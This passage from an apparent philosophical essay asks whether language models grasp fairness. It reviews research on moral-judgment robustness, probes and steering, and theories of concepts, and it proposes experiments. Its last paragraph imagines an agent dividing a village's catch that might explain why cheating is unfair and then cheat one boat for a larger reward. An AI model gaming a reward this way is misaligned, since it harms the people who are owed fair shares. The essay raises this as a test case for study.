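Kierans and colleagues use the example of fairness, which psychological questionnaires may show that a person or a model treats as important. But equality, equity, proportionality and fair procedure all count as fairness, and they lead to different verdicts, as Ana and Ben's rival splits show. A high fairness score doesn't show whether a model could derive any of these verdicts. Kierans and colleagues also report a study in which models answered consistently within each of two questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete offences, but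 their answers to one conflicted with their answers to the other. Someone who understood the abstract principle should be able to recognise when an act breaks it, although people often fail at this too.

### When the labels change the verdict

A competent judge's decision does not depend on how the options are labelled. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested whether language models meet this standard, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group of people or another. An earlier researcher had labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" and drawn conclusions about whom the models would save.

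Oh and Demberg reproduced his results with Llama 2, a small model from Meta. When they relabelled the same options "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. Swapping the two original labels also changed the results considerably. Small changes of wording could disturb the preferences of every model they tested.

This instability casts particular doubt on whether language models grasp fairness, because treating like cases alike is a large part of being fair. A judge who gave a longer sentence to whichever burglar was listed second would be unfair, even if she could explain justice well.

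Still, the results are less damaging than they look. In these cases any choice kills somebody, and many of the invalid answers were refusals to choose for that reason. When a thinker has no settled view, something trivial may decide the answer. In cases without a dilemma, the models were accurate and the wording mattered little. The models are also old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But the method remains useful. Anyone testing a model on Ana and Ben should check that its verdict stays the same when the two swap names and changes when they swap hours.

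Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors make a broader proposal in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them *because of* morally relevant considerations). They recommend testing for competence both by looking for evidence of it and by trying to break it. UAB, one co-author's university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision where the difference would matter. A model might rank patients correctly in every trial because the sickest patients happened to have the longest files, and it would then start making mistakes if a hospital shortened its files.

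Competence in this sense is close to the middle grade of grasp, since it requires sensitivity to the right reasons but not concern for the patients. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, instead define moral competence as the ability to *act* in accordance with moral principles. A model could have the first kind of competence without the second, and Snoswell and colleagues think that current models understand morality much better than they behave. The three-year-olds who said they should give away half their stickers but kept most of them showed a similar gap. However, the children's reasons show that they know a norm, while it is disputed whether a model's reasons show understanding.

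### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes before it answers, in case the answers alone mislead. Mazeika and colleagues calculated the utility of each outcome from a model's choices, then trained "linear probes", simple formulas that try to predict that utility from the model's internal numbers for the outcome. In larger models, the probes explained the choices almost as well as the calculated utilities did. Oh and Demberg mention that Schramowski and colleagues found a "moral direction" in models' internal representations. Phrases that people considered more acceptable lay further along it.

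Neither result is about fairness in particular. A general direction for approval could place cheating a partner close to littering without marking the cheating as unfair. A probe also shows only that someone can extract information from the model, not that the model uses it. Similarly, someone could estimate the temperature from a shop's ice-cream sales, even though the till doesn't use the temperature to record them.

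An experiment on fairness could go further by changing the model's internal numbers and observing the effect. *How AI Systems Think About Education* reports that Zou and colleagues have already altered models' behaviour this way. Researchers might look for a pattern that separates fair from unfair divisions of money, then check whether it also separates fair from unfair queues, examinations and prison sentences. They could then shift the pattern while the model judges Ana and Ben's 40/40 split. If the model's verdict and reasons changed together while its arithmetic stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it uses a single component to think about unfairness. This would not show that the model minds unfairness, but on the view that no values are needed, the model could grasp fairness without minding unfairness.

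### Grasp, judgment or imitation?

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) believe that base models already grasp moral concepts. On their theory, a concept consists of the links between an experience and everything it means and everything that means it. A child learns what fairness is by linking the word to effort, reward, norms and what people deserve. A language model learns such links from text, and it learns more of them than any child could because its text comes from a whole society. They also count the lack of a body as an advantage, since a body ties a thinker to one point of view.

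If grasping fairness means holding all of a society's conflicting uses of the word, as the theory claims, then training an assistant to share its developer's views narrows its grasp. Giving a model values would then harm its understanding. Pock and colleagues have a similar worry, and think such training removes moral systems that the base model already contains.

They also admit that text leaves things out, since a society's writing may barely mention people with strong oral traditions. If the fishing villagers never wrote anything down, the model might reproduce every written theory of fairness and still give the wrong answer about the boat.

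Pock and colleagues also make the more serious concession that models lack intentionality (the directedness of a mind towards its objects) and fail to give one context priority over another. A villager voting on the film company's money can't use every sense of "fair" at once, so she has to decide what matters here. A prompt can partly solve this by telling the model to answer as the villagers would, but then the person who writes the prompt has chosen the outlook. The theory therefore makes a good case that models hold the material of the concept, but a weaker one that they can extend it unaided.

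Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, sets a higher standard. In making a moral judgment, a person steps back from what she wants to do and asks whether it would be right. However the act is described, for example as keeping a promise or maximising happiness, she can still ask whether it is good. Sparks thinks a system that predicts human verdicts would not step back in this way, and would risk entrenching the morality of one time and place.

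A system that maximises a fixed reward fails for a different reason. It has something like a motive, but it can't ask whether maximising the reward is right. Sparks considers the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. This is better, but the machine might become certain of people's preferences, and those preferences might be evil, so it would still need to be able to ask whether it should satisfy them. Sparks thinks nobody yet knows how to build such a machine, but doesn't think it is impossible.

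If moral judgment requires this, a system without values can't make moral judgments, because it has no motives to step back from. But Sparks's account applies better to deciding what to do than to understanding what is unfair. When Ben asks whether he should keep 40, he has to step back from his own wish for the money. The judge who calls the burglar's sentence unfair is assessing what another court did, and her own motives needn't be involved.

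However, Sparks's point about prediction also applies to the judge, who must be able to think a punishment is unfair even when everybody approves of it. A model can produce the sentence "The whole town is wrong," since reformers have written many like it. It is harder to tell whether the model can find an injustice that no reformer has noticed.

Others think it is premature to say that language models understand. Fluent language ordinarily comes from someone with thoughts and feelings, so people infer a mind from the words alone. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Users credited even ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, with empathy. So a model's moving paragraph about Ana's six hours is poor evidence that it understands her complaint, since the model learned from a great many moving paragraphs.

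This warning about evidence doesn't prove that models lack understanding, and Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be right. Calling the output imitation doesn't prove it either, since apprentices imitate and some of them come to understand the trade. Haugeland's followers would say that a model that cares about nothing can never come to understand fairness, but they would also say that it can never understand triangles, so their objection isn't specific to moral concepts. It is more useful to distinguish a model that repeats old explanations from one that can produce a good explanation for a case unlike any in its training text.

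### Values in the training text

Even if a base model passed every test of sorting and explaining, McDowell's defenders could point out that it learned from people who resented small shares, argued about criminal sentences and wrote to newspapers about taxes. The model would depend on what those people wrote, as a forecasting program depends on weather records. Its success might show that an outlook can be modelled, but not that concepts of fairness could exist if nobody had such an outlook.

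The defenders are right about this, but it does not show that each thinker needs values. They might say that training has brought the model inside the villagers' outlook, but that reply depends on what being inside means. If it means only being able to continue the villagers' usage as they would, the claim that outsiders can't do this is true by definition and so uninteresting. If it means caring about what the villagers care about, a successful base model would be a counterexample, unless it cares after all. If it means representing their concerns accurately, the condition is plausible, but a thinker could meet it without sharing those concerns.

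A defender could choose the last of these and still keep much of McDowell's view. The model would have learned from its training text the point of calling something unfair, not a neutral feature that all unfair acts share. Its success would leave his argument about shapelessness intact, but would refute the further inference that anything that understands the concept's point must have values.

### Experiments that could separate the readings

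One experiment would use a concept that people invented after the model's training ended. Suppose that players of a new online game start calling some ways of sharing treasure "skimmed", and record their verdicts in disputes. Researchers could give a base model fifty of the verdicts and have it predict the next fifty. They could give a second copy the same verdicts along with the players' explanation of what is wrong with skimming. If only the second copy does well, that suggests that applying the word to new cases depends on grasping its point, as McDowell would expect. If both do well, the pattern in the verdicts may be enough, though a model can also infer the point from what it learned about fairness in training.

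Researchers could base the word on a strange concern, so that old knowledge helps less. For example, a community might call a gift "echoing" if it makes the receiver too much like the giver, which they find shameful for both. The model would have to judge whether it is echoing to teach someone your trade, or to give your sister a coat like yours in another colour. Human volunteers could answer the same questions, and researchers could keep the cases on which most of them agreed independently. The volunteers can draw on their own experience of shame, while the model has only what people have written about it. If the model fell further behind the volunteers as the concerns became stranger, that would be some evidence that having values helps.

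Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it would test more directly whether values make a difference. The assistant might do better only because it was trained to answer questions, so the test also needs a third version, trained to answer questions about an unrelated subject such as chess problems or recipes. If the assistant beat that version on new disputes about fairness, the training on human preferences must have added something. It might have added values, or just more information about what people approve of, and researchers would have to vary the amount of information to find out which.

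A more radical experiment would remove evaluative talk from the training text, leaving records of who did what and who received what, without complaints, praise or words like "fair". Researchers would then give the model a few hundred verdicts and test how well it extended them to new cases. Success would count heavily against shapelessness, because the model would have found the pattern in largely neutral facts. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the text would also have lost much of what people need to know about one another. The removal could never be complete, because a record of a strike contains a complaint even if nobody says "unfair".

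None of these experiments tests for the highest grade of grasp, at least on Dishaw's version, where a thinker has to see that unfairness bears on what it should do. To test for that, researchers could put an agent in charge of dividing the village's catch and offer it a larger reward for cheating one of the boats. The agent might explain why cheating would be unfair and then cheat, like the hedge fund manager. Or it might divide the fish fairly, week after week, and give up the larger reward. But anyone who took this fair division as proof that the agent appreciated fairness would also have some reason to say that it had come to value fairness, so it would no longer be a clear example of a system without values.
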